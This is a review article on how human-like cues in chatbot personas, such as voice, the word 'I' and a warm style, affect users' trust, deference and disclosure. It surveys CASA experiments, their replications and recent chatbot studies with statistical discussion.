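# How Human-like Cues in AI Personas Affect Users' Deference and Disclosure

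## The media equation, human-like cues and how their effects are measured

Many chatbots built on large language models now speak aloud, call themselves "I", go by a name and write in a warm tone. Researchers call such features, which resemble those of a person, human-like or anthropomorphic cues. These cues and the way a model describes itself make up its persona, the stable character it presents to users. Communication researchers have studied how people respond to such cues since the early 1990s, first in desktop computers and later in websites, voice assistants and robots. Much of their work concerns trust, but it also bears on whether users defer to a system, which means accepting its answer without independent grounds or checking, and whether they disclose personal information to it.

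*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 2,165 adults in the United States each used one of four versions of a simulated chatbot. The chatbot either printed its answers or read them aloud, and introduced them with either "Here's what the system found" or "Here's what I found". Participants put twenty ready-made questions to it on medication, health, careers, travel and cooking, including one about the usual dose of Levaquin, an antibiotic. Apart from the opening phrase, the answers were worded identically, so their content cannot explain any difference in how people treated them. The questions are whether people treat a spoken, first-person answer differently, by how much, and whether the difference extends to what they do, such as taking the dose without checking it or telling the system why they need the drug.

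### The media equation

Reeves and Nass, two communication researchers at Stanford, argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people respond to computers, television and other media as they respond to real people and places. To test this, they took published findings about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the experiments again. In one of their thirty-five studies, users rated a computer more favourably when that same computer asked for the rating. Researchers call this research programme CASA, for "computers are social actors".

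Reeves and Nass gave an evolutionary explanation. For nearly all of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain treats whatever seems social as human first and corrects itself later, if at all. The correction takes effort, and people tend not to make it when they are tired or busy. Expertise should therefore not prevent the response, and Reeves and Nass deliberately chose experienced computer users for their politeness experiments. Those users insisted afterwards that they would never be polite to a machine. On this account, their denials don't count against the theory, because the response is automatic and unconscious. Since the theory is hard to refute by asking people questions, it has to be tested by comparing how they respond under different conditions.

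Reeves and Nass also held that minimal cues, even plain text on a black-and-white screen, were enough to prompt social responses. If so, users already treat a text chatbot that calls itself "the system" as a social actor, and adding a voice may change little. An experiment that compares a plain chatbot with a human-like one measures only the effect of the extra cues, so its result, whether null or positive, cannot show whether the media equation holds.

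### Mindlessness, belief and the imagined programmer

In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) gave the automatic response its current name, mindlessness. The term comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer and means following a familiar script without attending to the features of the situation that make it inappropriate. A cue such as a voice prompts users to apply rules they learned from dealing with people, even though the machine can't be hurt or flattered. Nass and Moon distinguished mindlessness from anthropomorphism, which they defined as a "thoughtful, sincere belief" that the object has human characteristics. A user who thanks a chatbot out of habit is responding mindlessly, while one who thanks it to avoid hurting its feelings is anthropomorphizing it.

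Later researchers found that distinction hard to maintain. Many now use "anthropomorphism" for any attribution of human qualities, deliberate or not, so Xu, Chen and Huang (2022), in *Deep mind in social responses to technologies*, distinguish between mindless and mindful anthropomorphism. The evidence they review is mixed. Kim and Sundar (2012) found that people who denied that a website was human-like still attributed personal qualities to it. This looks mindless, but filling in a questionnaire takes some thought. By contrast, Fischer and colleagues (2011) saw some people laugh when a robot greeted them as a person would, which suggests that they had noticed something odd.

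In a different approach, Xu and colleagues asked 834 participants to compare pairs drawn from fourteen technologies, including hardcover books and smart speakers. Participants judged how much the two differed in trustworthiness and in giving the feeling of dealing with a social being. Half first ticked the social cues that each technology offers, while the other half made their comparisons before anyone had mentioned cues. The two halves produced nearly the same pattern of judgments, with correlations of 0.90 for trustworthiness and 0.94 for the social feeling. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence for mindlessness, because people with no prompt to think about cues seem to have used them anyway. The inference is not conclusive, because two groups that both reflected carefully on familiar devices would also agree, and no participant was using any of the devices during the experiment.

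Another objection is that the responses are social, but that users are perhaps being polite to the person who wrote the program rather than to the computer. Reeves and Nass replied that none of their participants reported thinking of a programmer, and that those who worked with two computers assumed the same person had programmed both. Politeness towards that programmer would have affected both machines' ratings equally, yet the ratings depended on which machine asked. Paul Dourish, then at Apple's research laboratories, was not satisfied, because an object can carry social meaning without being taken for a person. As he pointed out in a review of *The Media Equation*, a reader who crumples up an annoying newspaper is not reacting to it as a social actor.

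Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, tested whether people using a computer have its programmer in mind. All participants went through an identical session, but the experimenters told some that they were dealing with the computer and others that they were dealing with the people who had written the software. If users think of the programmer anyway, the label should make no difference, but the two groups' responses differed significantly. A second study replaced the programmer with a "networker", an imagined person in another room, and the two groups again differed. Sundar and Nass concluded that people respond to the computer as an independent source.

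The two studies are evidence against the idea that people usually respond to an imagined programmer. But they don't fit easily with the strict form of the media equation either. If people treated a computer just as they treat a person, the label might be expected to matter little on that theory too. Part of the problem may be looking for a single source. Solomon and Wash argue in *Human-What Interaction?* that a computer user faces many possible sources at once, including the hardware, the engineers and the company, and can engage with only some of them at a time. A chatbot user might respond to the named persona while chatting and to the company when a question about privacy comes up.

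### Stock beliefs about machines

People also have preconceptions about machines, and researchers call the habit of judging by them the machine heuristic. *Machine heuristic* (2024) presents a seven-item scale for how strongly a person relies on these preconceptions, and six groups of labels that people attach to machines: expert, efficient, fair, complex, rigid and superfluous.

Human-like cues can weaken the impression that a machine is expert and impartial. To a user who thinks of machines this way, "the system found" may sound like output from a database, whereas "I found" suggests someone who might have an opinion. A user who thinks of machines as rigid and insensitive to people may need the warmth that the first user distrusts. The same cue could then raise trust in some people and lower it in others, and the average effect would be close to zero. The task presumably matters too, since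 the expertise and impartiality attributed to machines are more important for deciding a drug dose than for giving advice about a bereavement.

The conflict is sharper for disclosure. Reeves and Nass themselves noted that people asked about sensitive topics are more likely to tell the truth to a computer than to another person. If this is because a machine does not judge them, a more human-like persona could make users less candid, even while its friendliness encourages them to talk more. The machine heuristic and social scripts are both mental shortcuts, so knowing that a user is answering without much thought is not enough to predict which one the user will follow.

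### From cue to behaviour

In the usual account, a human-like cue changes behaviour in three steps. The cue leads the user to attribute some human quality to the system, this attribution raises trust (the belief that the system is accurate or well-meaning), and trust makes the user more willing to defer or disclose. Any one of these steps can fail while the others hold.

In the Levaquin experiment, for example, saying "I" instead of "the system" did not change how human-like people found the chatbot, so that cue failed at the first step of the chain. The voice did make the chatbot seem more human-like, but it did not change ratings of its overall trustworthiness. The voice also led people to rate individual answers as more accurate, but overall it did not make them less likely to say they would check those answers elsewhere. That stated intention is the experiment's closest measure of deference,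 although it is not a measure of behaviour. A cue can also affect ratings without making the chatbot seem more human-like. A voice, for instance, might improve an answer's ratings by holding people's attention or making the answer easier to follow.

Cohn and colleagues also found that people who scored the chatbot as more human-like rated it as more trustworthy, an association very unlikely to be due to chance. This correlation does not show that making a chatbot more human-like earns it more trust, because people randomly assigned a more human-like version did not rate it as more trustworthy overall. Random assignment compares groups that are alike except for the cue, whereas the correlation compares people who may differ in other ways. Some may give high ratings to everything, and others may just have thought the answers were good. Competence was also one of the five qualities that made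 up the anthropomorphism score, and people who find a system competent will usually find it trustworthy too. It is also possible that trusting the chatbot led people to see it as more human-like.

Warmth is a plausible common cause of trust and anthropomorphism. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,000 interactions between people and language models. Warmth predicted both trust and anthropomorphism, while competence predicted only trust. A warm style could therefore raise both ratings without either affecting the other, and a competent system could gain trust without seeming more human.

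The measured strength of such links depends partly on what a questionnaire counts as human-likeness. *The Right Kind of Human-Like* (Ischen, Wang and Smit, 2026) used responses from 373 people to separate human-like appearance, human-like capacities such as thinking or feeling, and human-like personality, which it takes to include warmth and competence. If a questionnaire scores warmth as part of human-likeness, a finding that warm chatbots seem human-like is partly true by definition.

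### What the measures capture

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask for a rating. After every answer, Cohn and colleagues asked participants how accurate it was, how risky it would be to rely on if it were wrong, and whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they asked about overall trustworthiness. The voice affected only the accuracy ratings, so whether it raised trust depends on which question is used to measure trust.

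In an investment game, a participant shows trust by risking money, handing it to a partner in the hope of a good return. Cohn and colleagues cite an experiment by Torre and colleagues (2018) in which people invested more with a system that had a standard southern British accent than with one that had a regional accent, but only when the system paid good returns. The amount invested measures confidence in how a partner will behave, which is not quite the same as confidence that its facts are right.

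Deference needs a separate test, in which researchers plant errors and count how often users adopt them, ideally comparing them with a group that answers without help. Accepting wrong answers is better evidence of deference than accepting correct ones, because a user who accepts a correct drug dose may have known it already. Compliance, which means doing what the system asks, differs from deference because a person can follow a chatbot's instruction out of politeness or boredom without believing anything it has said.

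What people say they would disclose differs enough from what they do disclose that the two need separate names. Stated willingness is a person's answer to a question such as "Would you discuss your health with this chatbot?" Actual disclosure is what the person then tells the chatbot, which researchers score for breadth (the number of topics) and depth (how intimate the details are). Someone may tick "very willing" and then type only the name of a drug, or bring up a divorce ten minutes into a friendly exchange after ticking "unwilling".

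To compare results across such different scales, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores within a group). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a random member of the higher-scoring group scores above a random member of the other group about 56% of the time. At 0.8, this rises to about 71%. The voice's effect on anthropomorphism in the Levaquin experiment comes to roughly 0.17. With more than two thousand participants, an effect that small can be statistically significant yet impossible to notice in any one conversation.

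Small experiments, by contrast, can miss real effects. With eleven people in each of two groups, a difference has to reach a d of about 0.9 to pass the usual significance test, so a nonsignificant result is little evidence against a moderate effect. Equivalence testing can separate a negligible effect from an undetected one. The researcher chooses in advance the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.2 in either direction, and then tests whether the data rule out anything larger. The researcher can call the effect negligible only if the data pass this test. Cohn and colleagues ran no such test on overall trustworthiness. But with more than a thousand people on each side of the comparison between voice and text, they would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.2. Any effect of voice on overall trustworthiness was therefore probably smaller than that.

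## Which of the original experiments have been repeated, and with what result

Clifford Nass and his co-workers ran most of the founding experiments themselves, often with a few dozen students each, so other researchers needed to test the findings. A direct replication follows the original procedure as closely as possible, while a conceptual one tests the same idea with a different device or task. When a conceptual replication fails, it can be hard to tell whether the idea was wrong or the new device or task made the test a poor one. Researchers have run many conceptual replications of the CASA experiments, with mixed results, but very few direct ones. The best direct replication so far is of the politeness experiment.

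### How the politeness experiment works

People tend to be kinder about a piece of work when its author asks for their opinion than when somebody else does. In 1994, Nass and his co-workers published a first experiment testing whether people treat computers the same way, and Nass, Moon and Carney described the procedure in full in 1999. Heyselaar repeated the experiment with the original scripts at Radboud University in the Netherlands and reported it in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023).

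Each participant sits alone at a computer for a tutoring session. The computer presents twenty facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, and the participant marks how much he or she already knew about each. Everyone gets the same twenty facts, but the experimenter has said that the computer will pick them from a pool of a thousand to suit the person's knowledge. This deception makes the session feel like an interaction instead of a reading exercise.

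Participants then take a multiple-choice test of twelve questions. The computer scores it and tells every participant that they got the same eight questions right. As it goes through the answers, it also praises its own teaching with remarks such as "this computer performed extremely well", which should make it clear to participants that a positive evaluation would be the polite one.

Finally, participants rate the tutoring and the scoring on twenty-one adjectives, such as helpful, friendly and fair. Some do this on the computer that taught them, and others on an identical computer in the next room. The original also had a group that answered on paper. The questions have the same wording and layout on both computers. The program has no voice or face and calls itself "this computer", never "I". If people still give higher ratings on the computer that taught them, they are behaving as though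 it had feelings they could hurt.

### The original result and the replication

In the original experiment, the ten people who answered on the same computer gave an average rating of 5.6, against 4.5 from the ten who used the other computer. The published t statistic, which compares the difference with its margin of error, is 3.5. For two groups of n people each, Cohen's d is t × √(2/n), which here is 3.5 × √(2/10), or about 1.6. With an effect that large, a random member of the same-computer group would give a higher rating than a random member of the other group about 87% of the time.

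This is a very large effect for a walk to the next room, and groups of ten are too small to measure it precisely. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 0.5 to 2.6. Significant results from small experiments also tend to overestimate the effect. If the true effect were 0.3, an experiment of this size would usually fail to detect it, and a significant result would require a d of about 0.9 or more, at least three times the true effect. Because journals are more likely to publish significant results, a large d in a small published experiment is weak evidence that the effect is large.

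Heyselaar tested 132 people, 74 on the same computer and 58 on the other. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7, and d was −0.03. With groups of this size, the standard error of d is about √(1/74 + 1/58), or 0.175, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.3. The original estimate of 1.6 is far above this range, and the original's entire 95% interval is above it too.

A small effect remains possible. Heyselaar chose the sample size to give an 80% chance of detecting a d of 0.5. For a d of 0.2, the chance was about 20%, and her data would not pass an equivalence test with 0.2 as the limit. Detecting an effect that small with the same 80% chance would take nearly 800 people.

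The original experiment found a second sign of politeness. People who tell white lies tend to give similar answers, so ratings should vary less from person to person when people rate a computer on that same computer than when they rate it on another one. In that experiment, the average standard deviation was 2.0 on the same computer and 2.5 on the other. Heyselaar found 2.2 and 2.1, a difference that was not significant and went slightly in the opposite direction.

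### Objections to the replication

Heyselaar raises one serious objection herself. People now tend to assume that computers share data, so participants may have thought the first computer could access what they typed into the second, and might therefore have been polite on both. The averages fit this explanation rather well, since both new groups scored close to the original same-computer group and well above the original different-computer group. But ratings by Stanford students in the 1990s and by people recruited at a Dutch university in 2022 are not really comparable, and the newer participants may just have liked the lesson more. A paper questionnaire would have helped to settle the matter, because nobody would expect a computer to have access to answers written on paper. Heyselaar left that condition out because people may answer differently on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness.

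Another limitation is the sample, which was three-quarters women and had an average age of about 23. No group evaluated a human tutor, so we don't know whether these participants would have flattered a person in the same situation. If they wouldn't, their frankness towards a computer is weak evidence of how they see computers. Facts about American dating may also have interested participants less in Nijmegen than at Stanford. Such differences could hide a small effect, but they are very unlikely to reduce a d of 1.6 to zero.

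Heyselaar proposes that people respond socially to a technology only while it is new to them. She writes in her title that the theory "no longer" applies, which assumes that it once did. The figures are just as compatible with an effect that was always small or absent and that the first experiment overestimated. Two experiments thirty years apart can't distinguish between these explanations. Either one counts against the strict form of the media equation, because Reeves and Nass held that the response is automatic and that experience does not remove it.

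The replication covers one of many findings, on a machine with almost no human-like cues. It is not evidence of how people respond to a chatbot that speaks or says "I".

### Politeness in children and towards robots

There were signs well before 2023 that the original results might not replicate. *The Effects of the Media Equation on Children* (Chiasson, 2004), a master's thesis at the University of Saskatchewan, repeated the politeness experiment with 33 university students and 39 children aged ten to twelve, using a lesson about animals. It compared answers given on the same computer with answers given on paper, so the objection about shared data does not apply.

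The adults showed no significant politeness. Averaged over all the questions, they gave 3.70 out of 5 on the computer and 3.65 on paper. The gap was wider on the seven questions about the computer itself, where they gave 3.86 and 3.68 (d of about 0.4). But the sample was so small that the 95% interval for d runs from about −0.3 to 1.1, so the thesis gives little reason to think that adults aren't polite to computers.

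The children rated the computer at 4.49 when it asked the questions and 4.03 when they answered on paper, a statistically significant difference of about one standard deviation. Their ratings of the lesson, the scoring and their own experience were not significantly better when the computer asked. Politeness would produce this pattern, since only the questions about the computer gave the children a reason to be polite to it. However, this was one significant result among several tests, so it may be due to chance. Children may also answer more cheerfully on a screen, but then their other ratings should have risen too.

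FORRT's *Are People Polite to Computers?*, the entry on the 1999 paper in a database of replications, lists only one attempt, a conceptual replication with a robot by Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020). Their data did not support the hypotheses, although a robot has more human-like cues than a desktop computer and so might seem more likely to elicit politeness. The entry omits Chiasson's thesis and Heyselaar's experiment, so anyone who relied on the database would underestimate how often researchers have tried to repeat the original work.

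### Computers as teammates

The original teammate experiment bears more directly on deference, because it measured how far people changed their answers to match a computer's. In *Can computers be teammates?*, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996) gave 56 students the Desert Survival Problem, in which people imagine being stranded in a desert and rank twelve items by their importance for survival. The computer then presented its own ranking and commented on each item, and the students ranked the items again. The students did not know that the program derived its ranking from theirs by a fixed rule, so that it disagreed with everyone to the same degree.

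The experimenters varied the team label and the stakes independently. Half the students belonged to a "blue team" with a "blue computer", and the rest were "blue individuals" working with a "green computer". Half of each group expected to receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the other half expected an evaluation of their own work alone.

Students who expected a shared evaluation felt more like part of a team, thought the computer's information was better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to the computer's. The published statistics imply a d of about 0.9 for the change in rankings. The team label had no detectable effect on any measure. But with 28 students on each side, the margin of error is about half a standard deviation in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Nass and colleagues argued that the sample size didn't explain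 the result because the test statistics for the label were so low, but low test statistics don't rule out a modest effect in a sample this small.

It is also unclear whether the shared evaluation worked by making the computer a teammate, because a student whose result depends on the computer's has a practical reason to take its advice seriously. No student worked with a human partner, so the paper's claim that a computer teammate has the same effects as a human one is based on a comparison with earlier research on people.

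Chiasson repeated this experiment too, but left out the expected evaluation by specialists, which was the part that had worked, because she felt children should not be put through it. She kept the colours and team labels, and only hinted at a joint result by speaking of "your team's choices". Participants picked five useful items out of eight, and the computer always disagreed about three of them. Adults on a team changed an average of 1.5 choices to match the computer, compared with 1.6 for adults working as individuals. This agrees with the original experiment, in which the label alone had no effect.

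Children on a team changed an average of 2.3 choices, against 1.7 for those working as individuals (d ≈ 0.8). None of their ratings of the computer, including how far they trusted its information, differed significantly between the two conditions. If the result is real, the team label made children defer more to the computer without making them say they trusted it more. But each condition had only about twenty children, and nobody seems to have repeated the original shared-evaluation design with adults.

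### Returning a favour

In 1997 Fogg found that people did more favours for a computer that had helped them. Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, repeated parts of that experiment with psychology students at the University of Utah. The computer offered to look up information for the desert problem. In the helpful version, it appeared to search 647 database entries for 22 seconds and returned relevant facts, and the participant then scored 47 out of 50. In the unhelpful version, it appeared to search 89 entries in two seconds and returned trivia, such as the history of flashlights, and the participant scored 13.

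The computer then asked participants to help it in return by ranking colours by brightness, a dull task they could stop at any time. Each set of colours counted as one favour. The 54 people in the analysis did about eleven favours on average, and those who had used the helpful computer did not do significantly more than the rest. In the helpful-computer group, more agreeable people did fewer favours. Gerritsen and colleagues expected the opposite if people treat computers as they treat one another.

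This does not strongly refute Fogg. The number of favours varied so much that only a difference of about six between the two groups would have been significant. Gerritsen and colleagues also removed seven people who had done exceptionally many favours, because they regarded them as a different population, but some of these people may have been the ones who felt most obliged.

### Gender stereotypes and voices

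Nass, Moon and Green (1997) tested whether a voice is enough to make people apply gender stereotypes to a computer. Forty people used computers with voice output and no other suggestion of gender, and they applied all three of the stereotypes tested. The finding still matters for product design, since about 70% of voice assistants offered only a female voice, according to figures cited in *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022).

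No one seems to have directly replicated the voice experiment. Anyone repeating it with a current assistant would first have to check which gender, if any, people hear in its voice. Otherwise, a null result could mean either that people no longer stereotype machines or that the voice did not convey a gender. For now, the finding rests on a single experiment with forty participants and any support from conceptual replications.

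### Chatbots

One chatbot experiment has been closely repeated. In 2019, Liebrecht and Van der Weegen studied the effect of a personal, informal writing style, known as a "conversational human voice", in brand chatbots. *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* (2026) reports a near-replication from Tilburg University, done because chatbots had changed so much since then. The style again increased social presence, the feeling of dealing with a social being, which in turn made people like the brand more. The effects were generally smaller than in the original.

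In the near-replication, the chatbot's style had no significant overall effect on how warm or competent it seemed. This is odd if the usual account of human-like cues is right, because a personal style should then seem warm. As with politeness, the smaller effects could mean that users have changed or that the first experiment's estimates were too high.

Nobody seems to have repeated the politeness experiment with a language model, although it would be easy. A chatbot could teach a short lesson, praise itself and ask for a rating, either in the same conversation or through a separate survey. A second chat window would not replace the computer in the next room well, since many users would think both windows were the same chatbot.

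Recent papers on AI systems differ on what the original experiments established. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) presents their findings as settled, including the claim that people favour a computer on their own team, although the team label had no detectable effect in the original teammate experiment. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) accepts Heyselaar's result and asks which features, such as a name or an avatar, make people treat a computer socially again. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) holds that the core assumption of CASA is still valid, with desktop computers as a possible exception. That possible exception matters because the politeness and teammate findings came from desktop computers.

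| Finding | Original experiment | Repetition | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults are polite to a computer | 1994 and 1999; ten people per condition, d about 1.6 | Heyselaar, 132 people | Direct | No effect; a small one remains possible |
| The same, computer against paper | As above | Chiasson, 33 adults | Modified | No significant effect; too few people to tell |
| Children are polite to a computer | None with children | Chiasson, 39 children | Conceptual | Higher ratings of the computer only |
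| People are polite to a robot | None with robots | Leichtmann and Nitsch | Conceptual | Failed |
| A shared evaluation makes people conform to a computer | Nass and colleagues, 56 students | None found | – | Untested |
| A team label makes people conform to a computer | Same experiment; no effect | Chiasson, 33 adults and 39 children | Modified | No effect in adults; children conformed more |
| People return a computer's favours | Fogg, 1997 | Gerritsen and colleagues, 54 students | Partial | No significant effect |
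| A voice prompts gender stereotypes | Nass and colleagues, 40 people | No direct replication found | – | Unsettled |
| A personal writing style raises a chatbot's social presence | Liebrecht and Van der Weegen, 2019 | *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions* | Near-direct | Partly replicated, smaller effects |

### Talking to a program and talking to a person

Most of the CASA experiments compare one computer with another, so they can show that people respond socially to machines, but not that people respond as strongly as they would to a person. Even a perfect replication of the politeness experiment would leave that second part of the media equation untested.

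Shechtman and Horowitz, in *Media Inequality in Conversation* (2003), made that comparison. They had 130 students discuss the desert problem in writing with a partner, item by item. Some students believed the partner was another student in the room next door, and others believed it was a computer program. In fact, everyone received replies from the same script, so only the students' beliefs could explain a difference. Shechtman and Horowitz excluded only 12 of the original 142 students for suspecting that their partner was not what the experimenter had described.

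Students who believed their partner was human wrote about 35 words per comment, compared with 28 for those who believed it was a program, and spent longer on them. They also made many more statements that managed the relationship, such as compliments, personal remarks, advice and sarcasm. Shechtman and Horowitz counted an average of 11.9 of these per conversation with a supposed person and 2.8 with a supposed program (d of about 1.1). Two readers who did not know what the students believed guessed it correctly from the transcripts 79% of the time.

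The contrast was sharpest when the partner was pushy. In one version of the script, the partner gave orders ("Put it higher"). When assertive students thought a person was giving the orders, they responded with annoyance and sarcasm, making nearly three hostile remarks on average. They stayed calm when they thought the same orders came from a program.

Similarly, Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to engage or appease an interviewer when they believed it was human, and that they did not give a computer interviewer the same social status.

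These results contradict the claim that people treat computers just as they treat people, but they are consistent with a weaker version. The students who thought they were writing to a program still made 2.8 relationship statements on average. That may be the mindless social response that Nass and Moon described, or it may just be hard to write conversational English without such statements. Believing the partner was human did not change how expert the students thought the partner was. People can apparently give a program's advice as much credit as a person's while putting far less effort into the relationship. Like the students who thought they were writing to a program, most users of today's chatbots know they are dealing with one, but a language model responds to what they write, and the 2003 script did not.

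## Voice and the word "I"

A company can give a chatbot a voice or remove the word "I" from its answers without changing the information in them. Apple's guidelines for Siri advised against personal pronouns, while most language models now say "I" freely. The Levaquin experiment by Cohn and colleagues varied both speech and self-reference, so it allows a direct comparison of the two cues.

### Speech and "I" in one experiment

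The voice had a small effect on anthropomorphism, about 0.7 points on a scale with a maximum of 25. Its effect on perceived accuracy was also modest. Participants rated accuracy on a four-step scale from "not at all accurate" to "completely accurate", and the published model implies that a typical participant's chance of choosing the top rating rose from about 33% to 38% when the chatbot spoke. For questions about medication, the gain was less than half the average across all topics. Speech had no detectable effect on the other trust ratings, including how risky people thought a wrong answer would be.

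The effect of speech on accuracy ratings is probably less certain than its reported significance level (p < 0.001) suggests. Its standard error is about 0.004, compared with 0.03 and 0.04 for the effects on risk and checking, even though the same people gave all three kinds of rating and differed from one another by broadly similar amounts on each. With a standard error closer to the other two, the effect on accuracy would still be significant, but not overwhelmingly so.

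The chatbot's use of "I" had no general effect on any of the ratings, but it seemed to matter for two of the five topics. When the chatbot said "I", people rated its answers about medication as slightly more accurate and less risky to rely on, and its answers about careers as slightly less accurate and riskier. Each accuracy effect was a change of about two percentage points in the chance of a "completely accurate" rating. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the chatbot sound like an expert when it gave detailed information about drugs, but made its career information seem more subjective.

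The career result fits the idea that "I" weakens a machine's reputation for impartiality. The medication result is in the opposite direction, although expertise and impartiality should matter at least as much for a drug dose as for a career. Both effects are also much less certain than they appear if the standard errors in the accuracy model are too small. There is even weaker evidence that people were more likely to say they would check travel answers when the chatbot both spoke aloud and used "I". This was the only significant result among fifteen tests of the two cues in that model, which is about what chance would produce.

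The experiment was a weak test of self-reference. The pronoun appeared once per answer, in the phrase "Here's what I found", and participants saw that phrase twenty times. Cohn and colleagues acknowledge that participants may well have stopped reading it. The rest of each answer contained no opinions, feelings or other references to the chatbot itself. A null result for this phrase is therefore little evidence about how users respond to a chatbot that writes "I think" and "I'd be worried about that" throughout a conversation.

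The test of speech was better because the voice read out the whole answer. But it used only one voice, a synthetic female one, and the text stayed on the screen. Some earlier experiments found that a voice raised trust as well as anthropomorphism. In one that Cohn and colleagues cite, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a recorded human voice (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014). That car also had a name, Iris, so the voice may not explain all of the increase in trust.

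Two voices reading the same words can also affect listeners differently. In *Do AI voices follow social nuances?*, Rabin, Elyoseph and colleagues (2026) had 22 synthetic voices from Google and OpenAI read a 105-word script in a polite, formal style and in a casual one. All of Google's voices and most of OpenAI's spoke more slowly when instructed to be polite, and listeners could tell which style was which. A finding about one synthetic voice may not hold for another, or for the same voice given a different instruction.

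### A month of talking to ChatGPT

Participants in the Levaquin experiment used the chatbot once, with questions they had not chosen. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 adults for four weeks. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also assigned each person to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

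The trial measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot (such as distress at being without it) and problematic (excessive or compulsive) use. These measures show whether a voice draws people into a closer relationship with a chatbot, which is one of the main worries about human-like design, but they don't cover trust or deference.

People spent more time with a chatbot that spoke, averaging 5.6 minutes a day with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one, compared with 4.4 for text. This is the trial's clearest result about voice because it directly compares randomly assigned groups.

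When Fang and colleagues compared people who used the chatbot for equal amounts of time, both voice groups did slightly better than the text group on loneliness, dependence and problematic use. On the five-point scale of emotional dependence, the neutral-voice group scored about 0.07 lower than the text group, and the engaging-voice group about 0.11 lower. Emotional dependence scores were already low after the first week, averaging 1.45.

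These advantages shrank as daily use increased. Among heavier users, the neutral voice was associated with less time spent with other people and more problematic use than text was. But the amount of use was not randomly assigned, so people who were already withdrawing from others may have talked to the chatbot more and may have reacted differently to a cool, formal voice. Use was also low overall, averaging just over five minutes a day with a maximum of 28, so the estimates for long daily use depend on a small number of people.

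Comparing people at equal use is also difficult because the voices led people to spend more time with the chatbot, and more time was associated with greater dependence. Holding time constant leaves out any dependence that voice may have caused by increasing use. It may also make the groups less alike, because a person who talks to an engaging voice for ten minutes a day may differ from one who types for ten minutes. The small advantage of voice at equal use therefore does not estimate what would happen if a company switched its users from text to speech. The trial also cannot show whether any version was better than no chatbot, because every participant used one.

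The text and voice versions also differed in what they said. The text group used the default ChatGPT, while the voice groups used a version with additional instructions. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that the engaging voice was instructed to have a "delightful, spirited, and captivating" personality, express its feelings openly, and reflect the user's emotions. The neutral voice was instructed to be formal and efficient, whatever the user's emotional state. Automated classifiers rated the wording of about 47% of the text chatbot's messages as empathetic, compared with 43% for the engaging voice and 29% for the neutral one.

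Fang and colleagues used a language model to score how much personal information, thought and feeling users revealed in each conversation, and the text group scored highest. The text chatbot also made more self-disclosing statements, and users may have responded in the same way. Privacy is another possible explanation, since a person on a bus can type about a divorce but may not want to talk about it aloud. Users revealed more information and thoughts to the engaging voice than to the neutral voice, but no more feelings, even though the engaging voice's instructions encouraged emotional openness.

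The trial's comparison of the two voices comes closest to testing the effect of claimed feelings, but it cannot isolate that effect. The engaging voice sounded happier, used warmer words and was free to talk about its own emotions, and any of these could have produced the difference. A cleaner experiment would keep the voice and advice the same and vary only whether the chatbot claims to be glad, worried or curious. It would also need a version that expresses concern without claiming a feeling, such as "that sounds hard", to separate the effect of the claim from that of ordinary sympathy.

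Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each person in the voice groups a chatbot voice resembling a man's or a woman's. In an exploratory analysis, people whose chatbot's voice seemed to be of the opposite gender to their own ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Random assignment makes this finding more credible than the trial's findings about personality or earlier chatbot use, but the researchers examined many such relationships, and some would reach significance by chance.

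### Enjoyment and perceived security risk

A voice might affect how people judge a system's security without making them trust its answers. The University of Kansas' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* (2026) reports that human-like vocal qualities made voice assistants more enjoyable. That enjoyment reduced the security risk users perceived and their intention to stop using the assistant.

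The link from enjoyment to perceived risk is harder to establish than the link from voice to enjoyment, because researchers can assign people to different voices but not to different levels of enjoyment. People who already worry little about security may find voice assistants more fun. Researchers also measured perceived risk and the intention to keep using an assistant through surveys rather than by observing behaviour.

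The Kansas result is compatible with the finding by Cohn and colleagues that speech left perceived risk unchanged. They asked how risky it would be to rely on a wrong answer, which depends mainly on whether the answer is about, say, a heart drug or salt. People can know that a wrong dose is dangerous and still not think about who stores the recording.

Enjoyment may also make people less cautious without any human-like cue. Penn State's *Interactive apps, AI chatbots promote playfulness, reduce privacy concerns* reports that when a mobile app was more interactive, people signing up found it more playful and were less alert to privacy risks. An app can be interactive without resembling a person, so if a human-like voice reduces worry about security, it may be because the voice is fun, not because users think of the assistant as human.

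### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

The word "I" may matter more when a chatbot expresses doubt. "I'm not sure" suggests that the system lacks the answer, while "It's not clear" suggests that the question itself may be unsettled. A user therefore has more reason to look elsewhere after reading "I'm not sure."

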